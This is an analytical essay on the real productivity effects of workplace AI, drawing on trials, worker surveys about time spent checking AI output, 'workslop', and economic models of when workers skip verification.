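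Copilot users wrote emails and summarised reports faster and better than non-users, although they saved very little time on the emails, according to Computing's *UK government trial of Microsoft 365 Copilot reveals no clear productivity boost*. Quality and accuracy varied considerably between tasks. Only eleven people took part, so one unusually careful or careless participant could change the result for a type of task. The exercises are therefore more useful as a model for larger trials than as evidence about Copilot.

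In the diaries, users also reported hallucinations, and the Department for Business and Trade found that staff were inconsistent about checking Copilot's output. It found no evidence that the time savings had made the department more productive, and colleagues without Copilot hadn't noticed any improvement either. Copilot may still have had an effect, since colleagues would find it hard to notice a few minutes saved. The pilot is also two years old, and Copilot may now give considerably better results.

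### Stopping early

AI can also lower quality without making mistakes, by making further effort less worthwhile. *Better Technology, Worse Motivation* (Chen, Gong and colleagues, 2025) found in an experiment with professional illustrators that AI sped up early progress but sharply reduced the benefit of continuing to work. In response, many of the illustrators gave up some final quality to save time.

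Suppose an illustrator working by hand reaches a quality of 5 out of 10 after an hour and gains another point with each further hour. With AI, she reaches 7 in ten minutes but then gains only a fifth of a point per hour. By hand, she might reasonably work for five hours and reach 9. With AI, four more hours would bring her to only 7.8, so she might stop at 7. She saves nearly five hours, but the customer gets a worse picture. The customer may still be happy with a 7 if it costs much less.

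Unlike the consultants, the illustrators chose to accept lower quality to save time. A better image model might make later work more productive again, or it might produce such a good first version that even fewer people keep working on it.

### More books, lower average quality

Average quality in a market can fall even if no existing producer's work gets worse. If ten books have 100 readers each, and AI lets other people publish twenty more with 20 readers each, the average falls from 100 readers to about 47. Yet none of the original books has lost a reader, and 400 people have found something new to read.

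*AI and the Quantity and Quality of Creative Products* (Reimers and Waldfogel, 2026) found that monthly e-book releases on Amazon roughly tripled between 2022 and late 2025, from about 100,000 to more than 300,000. Reimers and Waldfogel also ran the previews of about 48,000 books through a program that detects AI-written text. It found such text in almost none of the books from before 2023, but in more than 60% of new releases by late 2025.

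Reimers and Waldfogel measure a book's quality mainly by how many reader ratings it receives, which closely tracks its sales. After adjusting for category and publication date, they estimate that books containing AI text get 61% fewer ratings than other books. The star ratings of books with AI text are also about 0.2 points lower, out of 5. The number and popularity of books without AI text stayed about the same, so average quality fell because books with AI text were added to the market.

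Most of the gap reflects who uses AI. More than 40% of the books by authors who started after 2022 contained it, compared with about 10% of those by established authors. But Reimers and Waldfogel also found that books with AI did worse than books without it by the same author, which accounts for 35% to 40% of the gap. AI therefore didn't improve the typical user's book, but it let many users produce a book at all, or several in the time that one used to take. The difference between an author's books with and without AI shrank from 2023 to 2025, probably because the models improved.

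Readers seem to have benefited slightly. Reimers and Waldfogel estimate that books made with AI raised consumer surplus, the value buyers get beyond what they pay, by about 7% in 2025. A newer version of the paper, *AI and the Quantity and Usage of Creative Products*, describes the increase only as modest. The NBER's *How Large Language Models Are Reshaping the Book Market* (2026) separately estimates that readers gained about 5% because the number of books nearly doubled, but would have lost 13% if the number had stayed the same while average quality fell. However, the extra choice was among less popular books, and the 200 most popular new books in each category and month were no better than before.

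This calculation leaves out some harms. A medical handbook can be popular without being accurate, and the estimate of consumer surplus doesn't subtract the time readers spend sorting through three times as many books. Authors may also lose income even if readers gain. *Generative AI Floods and Dilutes the Market for Books*, a 2026 study of complete texts rather than previews, examines this. Krass explains in *AI-Assisted Writing* that the study's sample contained 14,419 self-published genre novels and other genre books. Books with substantial AI text made up 20% of the sample but only 12% of sales, and revenue per book fell in most genres. Books without AI text lost the most top positions in the genres where AI was most common.

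Krass also reports that the total number of books grew 38-fold from January 2023 to March 2026 while quarterly sales grew only 7-fold. This comparison exaggerates the problem because a running total that starts near zero grows quickly even if authors release the same number of books every month, whereas sales are counted afresh each quarter. The fall in revenue per book is better evidence of dilution.

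### Why the frontier still matters

As models improve, more tasks fall within their capabilities and errors on the rest become rarer, but not necessarily easier to predict. For *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 recent models on 544 questions that are easy for most people, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try.

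To test how consistently models were right, the researchers grouped the questions into sets of four close variants and calculated the chance that a model would answer all four correctly on four tries each, 16 answers in total. The five best models averaged 86%. The best, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 97.8% on a single try and 92.4% on this stricter measure.

Some of this drop is arithmetic. A model that is right 97% of the time, with errors falling at random, would get 16 answers in a row right about 61% of the time (0.97^16). The real models did better because their errors clustered on particular questions. On average, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model always got wrong, and half from questions that it got right on some tries and wrong on others.

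Users can't easily anticipate either kind of error. When one of the better models failed in a set of four variants, it usually failed on only one and answered the other three correctly every time. A user who gets a good answer to one question therefore can't be sure of the answer to a nearly identical one. Users also can't judge by how hard a question is for people, because questions that all four human testers had solved were no easier for the models than those that only three had solved. Many wrong answers were off by one or had a single wrong element, and in more than 80% of the failures the model expressed no doubt.

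These figures overstate how often AI fails at work. Kelly and colleagues built the test from questions that at least one model had already got wrong, and misread images caused 73% of the wrong answers. The models also had no tools, such as a program for counting or measuring. People answered the original version of each question correctly only 91% of the time. By that comparison, the best models were already more accurate than the average tester.

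When the error rate falls, each remaining error takes longer to find. Checking 100 answers at five minutes each takes 500 minutes. A perfect checker spends 12.5 minutes per error found if 40 of the answers are wrong, but nearly three hours per error if only three are. The checker can't save much time by looking only at the answers that seem difficult, because the errors may be in the easy ones.

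## How much time goes into checking AI output, and whose time is it?

People who use AI at work report spending from about one to more than six hours a week checking, correcting and otherwise managing its output. The best-known figures come from three surveys that software companies published in the first half of 2026. The companies counted different things, which explains much of the spread.

### What the surveys counted

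*Beyond Productivity* (Workday, 2026) estimates that rework cancels about 37% of the time that AI saves. Workday, which sells software for managing staff and finances, surveyed 3,200 people in November 2025. All worked at organisations with at least 150 employees and $100 million in annual revenue, and half were directors or more senior. Respondents estimated how much time AI saved them each week, and how much they spent clarifying, correcting or rewriting poor AI output they had received from others. Workday added up the midpoints of the ranges they gave and divided the time lost by the time saved.

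This calculation leaves out the time people spend fixing their own AI drafts, unless they had already deducted it from their savings. It also compares hours that may belong to different people. Workday says nearly four of every ten hours gained go to fixing AI output, but one worker may save ten hours while a colleague who saves none spends four fixing AI output.

The Work AI Institute is the research arm of Glean, which sells an AI assistant that searches a company's own data. In December 2025 and January 2026, the institute surveyed 6,000 full-time workers in the United States, Britain and Australia who did most of their work on a computer. *The Work AI Index 2026* (Hinds, Hoffman and colleagues, 2026) gives the workers' estimate that AI automation saved them about 11 hours a week. They also spent 6.4 hours a week on "botsitting", the institute's word for the work of making AI usable. That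 included 2.3 hours giving the AI context, 2.2 supervising its output, 1.7 debugging, and 0.2 on other chores such as cleaning up and switching between tools.

Zapier (2026), whose platform connects apps and AI tools, surveyed more than 1,100 people who used AI at American companies. Respondents spent an average of 4.5 hours a week revising, correcting and sometimes completely redoing AI output, yet 92% said AI made them more productive.

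| Survey | Respondents | What they estimated | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workday | 3,200 staff and leaders at larger organisations | Own time saved, and time spent fixing AI output from others | Rework equals 37% of time saved |
| Hinds and colleagues | 6,000 computer-based workers in three countries | Time saved by AI automation, and time spent making AI usable | 11 hours saved, 6.4 hours spent |
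| Zapier | More than 1,100 AI users at US companies | Time spent revising, correcting or redoing AI output | 4.5 hours spent |

These results are closer than they look. Glean's total includes time spent giving AI tools context, which is part of prompting, not verification. Without that time, Glean's respondents spent 4.1 hours a week on verification, close to Zapier's 4.5. Workday's figure is lower, but it covers only other people's output. A highly engaged employee loses 1.5 weeks a year by that measure, or about an hour and a quarter per working week.

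The average of 4.5 hours a week spent correcting AI output, reported in Zapier's *Most workers spend 3+ hours per week cleaning up AI workslop*, may not describe office workers in general. Engineering, IT and data staff averaged 5 hours and finance staff 4.6, but every other group listed averaged less than 4. For the overall average to be that high, probably more than half of the respondents worked in those technical and financial jobs. Answers also varied between individuals, with about 42% of respondents reporting less than three hours a week and 11% reporting ten or more.

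All these figures depend on people's memories, and estimates of time saved vary especially widely between surveys. In BCG's *AI at Work* (2026), 52% of 8,989 regular AI users said they saved at least eight hours a week. In Workday's survey, 85% of employees said they saved one to seven hours, so at most 15% could have saved eight or more. Most of Workday's employees also used AI regularly, so the difference in samples doesn't easily explain the gap. The Korean workers reported saving 3.8% of their time, which is only about an hour and a half in a 40-hour week.

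People's estimates of how long they spend checking AI output are probably unreliable. They may forget the many short checks that found nothing, which would make their estimates too low, or treat one infuriating afternoon of corrections as typical, which would make them too high. Logged hours would be more reliable.

### Before or after checking?

In Glean's figures, workers reported that AI saved them 11 hours. The figures support opposite conclusions depending on whether workers had already subtracted the time they spent supervising AI. If they hadn't, their net saving was less than 11 hours.

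| | If the 11 hours are gross | If the 11 hours are net |
|---|---|---|
| Hours saved before botsitting | 11 | 17.4 |
| Hours of botsitting | 6.4 | 6.4 |
| Hours left over | 4.6 | 11 |
| Share of the saving lost | 58% | 37% |
| Possible headline | Workers lose most of the time AI saves them | AI saves 11 hours a week even after checking |

The 37% in the table matches Workday's figure only by coincidence. Glean also reports that botsitting takes up 37% of the time people spend with AI, but that is a share of a different total.

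Glean itself favours the gross reading. Its *The hidden work of making AI usable* says more than half of the 11 hours come back in another form. The institute's head, Rebecca Hinds, gave the Financial Times a slightly different account. According to Newport's *AI Isn’t Breaking Work. It’s Already Broken*, she said workers weren't counting all of the time they spent waiting for AI agents. If they counted only some of their botsitting, the real saving is between 4.6 and 11 hours.

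The net saving could also be lower. Glean's *Workers Say AI Saves 11 Hours a Week* (2026) reports that AI automated 27% of respondents' output, and 27% of a 40-hour week is 10.8 hours. The match may be a coincidence too. But if the 11 hours are the time the automated work would have taken by hand, then all the time spent with AI must be subtracted, including the time spent producing the work. Since 6.4 hours is 37% of the time spent with AI, the total is about 17 hours, and people would be losing about six hours a week by using AI.

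A net loss of six hours is too pessimistic, because people also use AI for work they don't count as automated, and more than a quarter of the 17 hours went to learning the tools and building agents. Three-quarters of respondents said AI made them more productive. Still, the same survey can yield anything from a loss of six hours to a gain of 11, so it can't settle how much time AI saves. The Cognitive Revolution's *Babysitting the Machine*, an introduction to an interview with Hinds, gives the initial saving as 13 hours rather than 11.

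Glean also reports that only 13% of workers said their organisation was performing significantly better because of AI. This doesn't show that checking used up the time AI saved, because few employees can tell how their organisation would have done without AI, and a real improvement might not seem significant to them.

### Drafts that needed checking anyway

Even an accurate count of checking time would overstate the extra work that AI creates, because people checked drafts before they had AI. Suppose an editor spends four hours a week correcting AI drafts and used to spend three correcting drafts by junior writers. AI has added one hour of checking, but a survey covering only AI drafts would record four. Zapier's figure also includes revision, which most people do to their own writing too.

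Workday asked how carefully people check AI output compared with human work, but its report describes the answer in two ways. In one passage, 77% of a group of heavy users check AI output more rigorously than human work. In another, the same percentage check it with "the same or more rigor". The difference matters because someone who checks both equally carefully spends no extra time per document, though they may still check more in total if AI increases the number of documents.

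Some of the time is also well spent. Hinds and colleagues compared workers who said AI had improved both their productivity and the quality of their work with workers who reported weaker results. The first group spent 40% of its AI time on botsitting, against 33% for the second, and 79% of the first group had caught and fixed an AI error in the past month, against 64% of the second. Careful checking may have produced the better results, or the first group may have had jobs where AI was more useful and checking more worthwhile. Either way, a manager who tries to minimise checking time could easily make the work worse.

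The companies have a commercial interest in how people read these numbers, since customers might pay to reduce a large verification burden. Zapier, which sells "AI orchestration" tools, found that 97% of workers with access to such tools felt more productive. Hinds and colleagues put much of the blame on AI tools that lack a company's context, which Glean's product supplies. Workday, which sells personnel software, recommends investing in staff and redesigning their roles. The advice may be sound, but none of the surveys tested it by giving the remedy to some workers and withholding it from others.

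### Who does the most rework?

The figures Workday reports don't establish its conclusion that younger employees carry a disproportionate share of the burden. Workday bases this on people aged 25 to 34 making up 46% of the group it calls "Low-Return Optimists", enthusiastic users who spend a lot of time fixing AI output. But it gives no age breakdown for the whole sample. If 46% of all respondents were in that age range, they would be no more likely than anyone else to belong to the group.

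The evidence about occupations has the same weakness, and the surveys also differ. Human resources staff form the largest part of Workday's high-rework group, at 38%, while IT staff more often save time overall. In Zapier's survey, engineering, IT and data staff spent the most time on corrections, and human resources staff were below average at 3.8 hours. Both results can be true, because someone can spend five hours a week fixing AI output and still save ten. Zapier's respondents said data analysis, research and long reports needed the most correction, ahead of emails and marketing copy, which would help explain why technical and financial staff spend so long on corrections.

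Intensity of use has a clearer connection with rework. Hinds and colleagues divided workers by the share of their working time that involved AI.

| Share of work time involving AI | Spend at least 40% of AI time on botsitting | Clean up AI-assisted work at least weekly | Minutes per clean-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–19% | 35% | 20% | 19 |
| 20–49% | 65% | 30% | 22 |
| 50% or more | 74% | 39% | 23 |

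Heavier use alone would lead to more hours of botsitting, but it can't explain why botsitting also takes up a larger share of heavy users' AI time. They may be giving AI harder tasks, where it needs more context and makes more mistakes. Heavy users also tend to use several tools, and 60% of all workers said they had run the same prompt through more than one tool because the first answer wasn't good enough.

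The surveys appear to contradict each other on training. Workday found that 79% of the people who saved a lot of time and did little rework reported increased skills training, compared with 37% of the Low-Return Optimists. In Zapier's survey, trained workers spent about five hours a week on corrections, compared with two for untrained workers. Trained workers were also more likely to have seen a bad consequence of AI output, such as a customer complaint or a missed deadline (78% vs. 50%), but they were more likely to say AI made them more productive (94% vs. 69%).

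The most likely explanation for Zapier's result is that trained people use AI more, and for more important work. That also makes it hard to attribute their higher productivity to the training. Employers probably train people whose jobs suit AI, and people who already like the tools are more likely to take a course. If so, the trained group would have been more productive than the untrained group even without the training.

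A randomised trial of training would give a clearer answer. The brief prompting course in the BCG experiment didn't make consultants more accurate on the brand assignment, but longer training in checking AI output could well make them more accurate.

### Workslop

Sometimes the person who checks AI output isn't the person who used the AI. In September 2025, researchers at the coaching company BetterUp and Stanford University's Social Media Lab introduced the word "workslop" in *Harvard Business Review* for AI-generated work that looks polished but lacks substance. According to BetterUp's *The hidden cost of workslop*, 40% of the 1,150 American desk workers surveyed had received some in the past month. Recipients spent an average of one hour and 56 minutes dealing with each instance.

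Most workslop came from within the organisation. The Decoder's *AI-generated "workslop" is costing companies millions and hurting team morale, study finds* reports that 40% came from peers and 18% from staff to their managers. Another 16% came from managers or more senior staff, according to Particle.news' *‘Workslop’ Emerges as a Key Drag on Workplace AI, New Research Finds*. BetterUp found that 54% of managers had received workslop, compared with 38.5% of people who managed nobody. This makes sense, because a manager often reads a whole team's work. It also means that the rework often falls on people whose time costs more.

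Workslop "transfers the effort from creator to receiver", according to researchers quoted in Gizmodo. Economists call this kind of effect an externality, because one person makes a decision and somebody else bears part of the burden.

With AI, the 60-minute report from earlier takes its author 32 minutes including a full check. Skipping the check cuts that to 5 minutes, but three in ten reports are then wrong. If each faulty report takes its recipient 116 minutes to sort out, the average in BetterUp's survey, that adds an average of 0.3 × 116 = 35 minutes per report. The unchecked report then takes 40 minutes of the company's time, compared with 32 for the checked one. If two people each have to sort out the same faulty report, the total rises to 75 minutes, which is more than the 60 it would have taken without AI.

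A survey of the author would record a 55-minute saving in each of these cases. Only a survey of the recipients would show the time they lost, and they might not know that AI was the cause. In software, the recipient is usually the colleague who reviews the pull request. The recipient may also be a client or a member of the public, in which case no employer's figures include the lost time.

Sending workslop damages the sender's reputation if recipients recognise it. About half of recipients thought the sender less creative, capable or reliable than before, 42% thought the sender less trustworthy, and 32% were less willing to work with that person again. Fear of this reaction should discourage some people from sending unchecked work, but not those who don't realise their work is poor, or whose work is polished enough that nobody notices until later. Of the respondents, 53% admitted that at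 least some of the work they sent might be workslop.

### How large is the cost?

BetterUp estimates that workslop costs $186 a month per affected employee, or about $9 million a year for an organisation of 10,000 people. News reports often give the $186 as the cost per worker, but the $9 million works out only if it applies to the 40% who had received workslop:

10,000 × 0.4 × $186 × 12 ≈ $8.9 million

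Averaged over everyone, that is about $74 a month. At an assumed wage of $48 an hour, $186 pays for a little under four hours a month, the time taken by two instances of workslop. At the same wage, the organisation's annual payroll would be roughly $960 million, so workslop would cost it about 1% of payroll. A fairly modest saving from AI would cover that. BetterUp calls its estimate a minimum because it leaves out damaged relationships and staff turnover.

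The time per instance is also uncertain. In Glean's survey, people needed about 20 minutes each time they cleaned up AI-assisted work, less than a fifth of BetterUp's figure. Perhaps Glean's respondents included small corrections, while BetterUp's recalled the documents that had really annoyed them.

BetterUp's respondents also estimated that 15.4% of the work they received was workslop. If that average includes the 60% who reported receiving none in the past month, workslop would have to make up nearly 40% of the work the others received. This is hard to reconcile with two instances a month, unless they received very little work. The average may cover only people who had received some workslop, or the respondents may have guessed badly.

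Recipients can also be wrong about where bad work came from. People have always sent each other long, empty documents, and a reader who suspects AI may now label any of them workslop. The survey doesn't show how much time recipients lost to poor human work before 2022, so they may already have been losing some of the two hours before then. On the other hand, AI makes it much easier to produce a document that looks careful, so readers can rely less on clumsy writing and missing sections to warn them of bad work.

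BetterUp found 61% less workslop where team trust was high, and people who felt confident and in control of AI tools were half as likely to send it. These are correlations too, and BetterUp sells coaching meant to build these qualities. Teams may trust each other partly because their members don't send each other bad work. BetterUp and Stanford continued their research until March 2026, so the autumn 2025 figures reflect the start of that period and the tools people had then.

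### Knowledge decay

Uncorrected workslop may do further damage. In June 2026, Matthias Holweg, a professor of operations management at Oxford, and Thomas Davenport, a professor at Babson College, argued in *Harvard Business Review* that heavy use of AI can cause "knowledge decay", in which the information a company relies on for its decisions gradually gets worse. The Next Web's *Harvard Business Review warns AI ‘workslop’ is rotting companies from the inside* (2026) summarises the argument. Employees use AI to produce polished work that contains mistakes or lacks substance. Colleagues lose time correcting some of it and build on the rest, so errors accumulate across departments. Workers then stop trusting internal documents, and they rely on AI instead of developing their own expertise.

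Errors invented by AI can spread from one document to others. If an employee copies an invented sales figure from a colleague's memo into a forecast, and a third employee uses the forecast to set a budget, the company has three faulty documents that appear to confirm each other. An AI tool that searches the company's files may later present the figure as established fact. OODA Loop's *Your AI strategy may be training employees to stop thinking* quotes Holweg and Davenport, who expect people eventually to "start to lose trust in the processes that they rely on".

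Their main example is hiring. Applicants send recruiters large numbers of AI-written CVs, employers publish misleading AI-written job advertisements, and AI screening tools reject qualified people. Each side saves time by using AI but gives the other side less useful information. The externality is the same as with workslop, except that the two sides impose it on each other.

Whether errors accumulate depends on how many of them people catch. Suppose a document passes through five departments and each introduces an error into 5% of the documents that are still sound. If nobody corrects anything, about 23% of the documents are wrong at the end (1 − 0.95^5). But if each department also fixes half of the faulty documents it receives, the share levels off at just under 10%, however many departments there are. AI errors therefore cause a steady decline in quality only if checking is weak, or gets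 weaker as the volume of documents grows.

Holweg and Davenport's article combines existing evidence, including the workslop survey with its self-reported times, and presents no new data. It doesn't show that knowledge decay is happening, and nobody has yet tested the idea in a controlled study. The Next Web also mentions that in March 2026 Goldman Sachs found no meaningful relationship between AI adoption and productivity across the economy. Knowledge decay could contribute to that result, but so could slow adoption, poor measurement or workers using the time they save for other things.

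Holweg and Davenport think models trained on a company's own data can add value, and they worry more about public chatbots doing tasks that don't suit them. Better models should introduce fewer errors, and companies can use them to find contradictions and outdated figures in old documents, which few people ever had time to look for. AI could therefore either improve or reduce the reliability of a company's records. A blind audit of internal documents from before and after a company adopted AI could test which happens, by comparing departments that use it heavily with those that hardly use it.

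## When does a worker gain by not checking?

Other people bear much of the damage from an error in AI output, so a worker who passes the output on unchecked isn't necessarily lazy or too trusting. In *Delegation and Verification under AI*, Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026) use a mathematical model to work out when skipping the check is the worker's best choice and how that choice affects the employer. Their results follow from the model's assumptions and don't measure how many real workers behave this way.

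### What the worker chooses

For each task, the worker chooses d, the probability of handing it to AI, and s, how hard to check the result. Both run from 0 to 1. If the check finds an error, the worker redoes the task from scratch. The chance of success is

(1 − d) × p_w + d × p_a + d × (1 − p_a) × φ(s) × p_w

where p_w is the chance that the worker gets the task right by hand, p_a is the chance that the AI gets it right, and φ(s) is the share of AI errors that a check of effort s finds. The last term covers tasks that the AI gets wrong and the worker then notices and redoes correctly.

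The worker's effort is

(1 − d) × C_w + d × [C_v(s) + (1 − p_a) × φ(s) × C_w]

where C_w is the effort of doing the task by hand and C_v(s) the effort of checking. This resembles the earlier formula for net time saved, except that the worker now decides how long to check.

The worker's payoff is the benefit from success or the loss from failure, minus the effort. The employer's payoff has the same form, but the employer usually has more at stake and bears only part of the worker's effort, for example through wages. Giving workers AI can leave the employer worse off only because of these differences.

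### An example with numbers

In Huang and colleagues' default case, the worker succeeds 75% of the time by hand and the AI succeeds 65% of the time. The worker gains 8 from success and loses 6 from failure. The employer gains 14 or loses 12, and counts each unit of the worker's effort as only 0.3. The most thorough check takes 1 unit of effort. We assume the task takes 3 units by hand.

Workers differ in their checking skill, α. A worker who checks with thoroughness s finds a share φ(s) = 1 − 1/(1 + 2αs) of the AI's errors. With the most thorough check (s = 1), a worker with α = 0.15 finds 23% of them and a worker with α = 1 finds 67%.

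| | By hand | AI, unchecked (best choice at α = 0.15) | AI, checked (best choice at α = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of success | 75% | 65% | 80% |
| Worker's effort | 3 | 0 | 1.2 |
| Worker's payoff | 1.5 | 3.1 | 3.9 |
| Employer's payoff | 6.6 | 4.9 | 8.4 |

The worker who is bad at checking does best to hand over the task and not check the result. She gives up some chance of success but saves all 3 units of effort. A thorough check would take 1 unit of effort and bring her only about 0.6 units of benefit, because she would miss most of the errors. The same check would be worth 1.2 units to the employer, even after subtracting the employer's share of her effort.

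More generally, a worker who uses AI in this example gains by not checking at all when

2α × (1 − p_a) × [14 × p_w − C_w] < 1

The 14 is the worker's gain from turning a failure into a success, which is the benefit of 8 plus the avoided loss of 6. The left side is the return on the first bit of checking effort, which is 0.79 for the poor checker. The worker therefore gains by not checking when the AI is rarely wrong, when the worker has little at stake, when redoing the task is hard work, or when the worker is bad at finding errors.

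A worker gains from checking once α exceeds about 0.19. But workers just above that level check so lightly that the employer would still prefer them to work by hand, and this remains true until α reaches about 0.37. The skilled checker in the table puts in about 0.65 units of checking effort and finds 56% of the AI's errors.

### Small differences with large effects

Slight differences between workers can lead to very different behaviour. Each extra bit of delegation changes the worker's payoff by the same amount, so if it is worth handing over one task in ten, it is worth handing over all of them. With α = 0.15, a worker who needs slightly less than 1.4 units of effort to do the task by hand does it herself and succeeds 75% of the time. A worker who needs slightly more than 1.4 gives everything to the AI, checks nothing and succeeds 65% of the time. Their own payoffs are almost the same,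 but the employer gets 7.1 from the first and 4.9 from the second.

AI also widens the gap between good and poor checkers. Without AI, the two kinds of worker in the table are worth the same to the employer, because nobody needs their checking skill. With AI, the good checker is worth 8.4 and the poor checker 4.9. If the employer requires at least 6.4, the poor checker qualifies without AI but not with it. A slower worker who needs 4 units of effort by hand falls just short without AI, at 6.3, but qualifies with AI if α = 1, at 8.1.

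A small improvement in checking skill can lower both the chance of success and the employer's payoff. A worker who needs 1.2 units of effort to do the task by hand still prefers to do it herself when α = 0.25. When α = 0.28, she switches to AI with checking, which is slightly better for her, but the chance of success falls from 75% to 72% and the employer's payoff falls from 7.1 to 6.4. Training could have this effect if it makes people confident enough to use AI but not good enough at checking it.

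### How better AI can lower quality

Improving the AI can lower quality if it leads people to stop doing the work themselves. Suppose a worker with α = 0.15 is fast and needs only 1 unit of effort for the task. When the AI is right 65% of the time, she does the work herself. If an upgrade raises the AI's accuracy to 70%, she hands over the task and doesn't check the result. Her payoff rises from 3.5 to 3.8, but the chance of success falls from 75% to 70% and the employer's payoff falls from 7.2 to 6.2.

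People who already use AI also check less after an upgrade, but in this example the AI's greater accuracy more than makes up for it. The skilled checker from the table would find 53% of errors instead of 56%, but her chance of success would still rise from 80% to 82%.

The harm from the upgrade is also temporary if the AI keeps improving. For the fast worker, it appears when the AI's accuracy passes about 68% and disappears at about 74%, just below her own 75%. The default case assumes that the AI is less accurate than the worker. Where the AI is more accurate, as current systems are on many tasks, the employer also does better with unchecked delegation than with work done by hand. Checking is then worthwhile only if it adds enough to justify the effort.

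### One doctor's X-rays

Huang and colleagues also show how an employer could estimate the model's quantities from real records. They use a dataset in which 33 clinicians diagnosed chest X-rays with and without AI, and work through one clinician's figures for 38 cases. A case counts as a success only if all 14 diagnoses match the experts'. The clinician alone succeeded in 44.7% of cases, the AI alone in 36.8%, and the clinician with AI in 39.5%.

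These figures imply that the clinician found only 9% of the AI's errors, which corresponds to an α of about 0.11. According to the model, this clinician should work without AI. To meet a somewhat higher quality standard, the hospital could raise the clinician's α to 0.335, make the clinician faster, or raise the AI's accuracy to 43.2%.

The estimate is fragile. The percentages correspond to 17, 14 and 15 successes in 38 cases, so the clinician's measured ability to catch errors depends on one extra case. The clinician's recorded time per case was also longer with AI than without it, and became shorter only after Huang and colleagues subtracted an estimate of the time spent reading and entering results on the screen. They present the exercise as an illustration of how to use such data, and it provides no real evidence that the model is right.

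### Which assumptions matter?

The worker in the model knows exactly how often the AI is wrong. Huang and colleagues also consider workers who believe the AI is right 70% of the time when the true rate is 65%. More workers then delegate when they shouldn't. The fast worker above would hand over her tasks and get a payoff of 3.1 instead of 3.5 from doing them by hand, so her mistake hurts her as well as the employer. Workers who underestimate the AI stick to manual work more often, which reduces both the harm and the benefit from AI.

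It is also a strong assumption that the worker redoes a task from scratch, since fixing one wrong figure in a report takes much less time than writing the report. Huang and colleagues reduced the effort of redoing a task by 20% and found almost no change. That is a mild test, but the result is similar for the poor checker in the table even if corrections take no effort. She would start checking, but so lightly that she would find only about 5% of the errors.

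The sharp switches depend more on the assumptions. If relying heavily on AI creates growing burdens, such as the effort of fitting it into the rest of the work, some workers delegate only part of their tasks and the change becomes gradual. The change is also more gradual when averaged over easy and hard tasks. Time pressure makes unchecked delegation more common because some workers no longer have time to do the task by hand or check the AI's output properly.

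The assumption that each task stands alone is harder to remove. Huang and colleagues allow several rounds of checking on the same task, but they treat each round as an independent chance to find the error, and someone who has overlooked a mistake once will often overlook it again. More importantly, nobody in the model learns, gets out of practice or gains a reputation. A worker who expects the boss to remember last month's mistakes has more to lose from an error than a worker in the model does.

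Checking also never does harm in the model, but real people sometimes overrule an AI that was right. This happened in 4.9% of cases in the X-ray data, and Huang and colleagues excluded those cases.

The extensions show that the basic conflict doesn't depend on one convenient formula. They can't show how common the conflict is, because Huang and colleagues chose the default values to make the effects visible.

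### Paying people to check

Employers can encourage checking by giving workers a larger stake in getting the task right, but this becomes more expensive as AI improves. Suppose a check takes effort the worker values at $1 and finds any error. If the employer pays a bonus for each correct answer and the AI is wrong 10% of the time, the bonus must be at least $10 to make checking worthwhile. If the AI is wrong 1% of the time, the bonus must be at least $100. The employer would have to pay it on nearly every task, since most answers are right anyway.

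Yin, Su and Li (2026) prove in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* that when a scheme rewards only accuracy, the pay needed to keep people checking grows without limit as AI errors become rarer. This holds however elaborate the scheme is, and even if it includes random spot checks. The proof assumes workers can't be fined, so it applies less to jobs where a serious mistake can end someone's career.

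Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, professors at the Wharton business school, call this the human-AI contracting paradox. *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, from the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative, explains that an organisation might respond by delaying better AI, accepting occasional failures, or even choosing a less reliable system that keeps people alert. Accepting failures is often sensible. If an error costs $50 and happens once in a hundred tasks, a $1 check prevents only 50 cents of damage on average. The paradox is a serious problem mainly where errors are rare but do great harm, as in some medical or engineering work.

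Yin and colleagues propose planting errors in AI outputs. If 5% of the outputs contain a planted error and the worker gets $20 for correcting each one, a check that costs the worker $1 pays for itself however accurate the AI is. The employer pays about $1 per task on average. The scheme works only if workers can't tell planted errors from real ones, and workers spend some of their time correcting mistakes the employer planted.

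Employers who can observe checking could also pay for it directly. Huang and colleagues test a reward of 0.2 per unit of checking effort. In the example above, this lowers the skill level at which checking becomes worthwhile for the worker from 0.19 to about 0.15, so the poor checker would still narrowly prefer not to check. Improving her checking skill might help more. In the default case, it is usually a cheaper way to reach the required quality than making her faster at manual work, but this assumes that equal improvements in the two abilities cost the same, which nobody has measured.

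### The employer may change the job

A worker's gain from not checking may not last once the employer adjusts. *Toward a Bad Job Economy* (Fahn, Li and Sun, 2026) studies employers who can't observe effort and must use pay to make careful work worthwhile. It assumes that AI makes passable work much easier and careful work only slightly easier.

Suppose careful work always succeeds and costs the worker 3, while careless work succeeds half the time and costs 1. Success is worth 7 to the firm, which pays only for success. To make careful work worthwhile, the firm has to pay 4, so that the worker nets 4 − 3 = 1 from careful work and, on average, 2 − 1 = 1 from careless work. The firm keeps 3. Now AI lowers the cost of careful work to 2.9 and of careless work to 0.7. The firm would have to pay 4.4 for careful work and would keep only 2.6. It does better to accept careless work, which is worth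 3.5 on average, pay just enough to cover the worker's effort, and keep 3.5 − 0.7 = 2.8.

The worker and the firm both lose, even though AI has made every kind of work easier. The worker's surplus falls from 1 to 0 and the firm's profit from 3 to 2.8. Each worker would still choose to use the AI if allowed, since it reduces their effort at any given wage. The result depends on AI helping careless work more than careful work. It could reverse if a tool made checking much easier, or if the worker had good alternative job offers and the firm had to pay them well anyway.

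### Is checking the new bottleneck?

In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) extend the conflict over checking to the whole economy. They argue that computing power and accumulated knowledge keep lowering the cost of automating tasks, while the cost of verifying the results falls much more slowly because verification depends on human time and experience. A manager who can judge one agent's work well may not have time to judge the work of a hundred. The ability to check results and take responsibility for them therefore becomes the scarce input.

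In their model, useful capacity for measurable work is human time plus the verified share of what AI agents produce:

L_m = T_m + s_v × L_a

Suppose people do 100 hours of such work and agents do the equivalent of 900. If people can verify 20% of the agents' work, the useful total is 100 + 180 = 280. If the agents' output then doubles to 1,800 but the verified share halves to 10%, the useful total is still 280. Unverified output does not count as useful and, in the model, causes hidden damage. A firm may still deploy unverified agents because it keeps the gains while others bear much of the risk. It faces the same choice as the poor checker, with society in the place of her employer.

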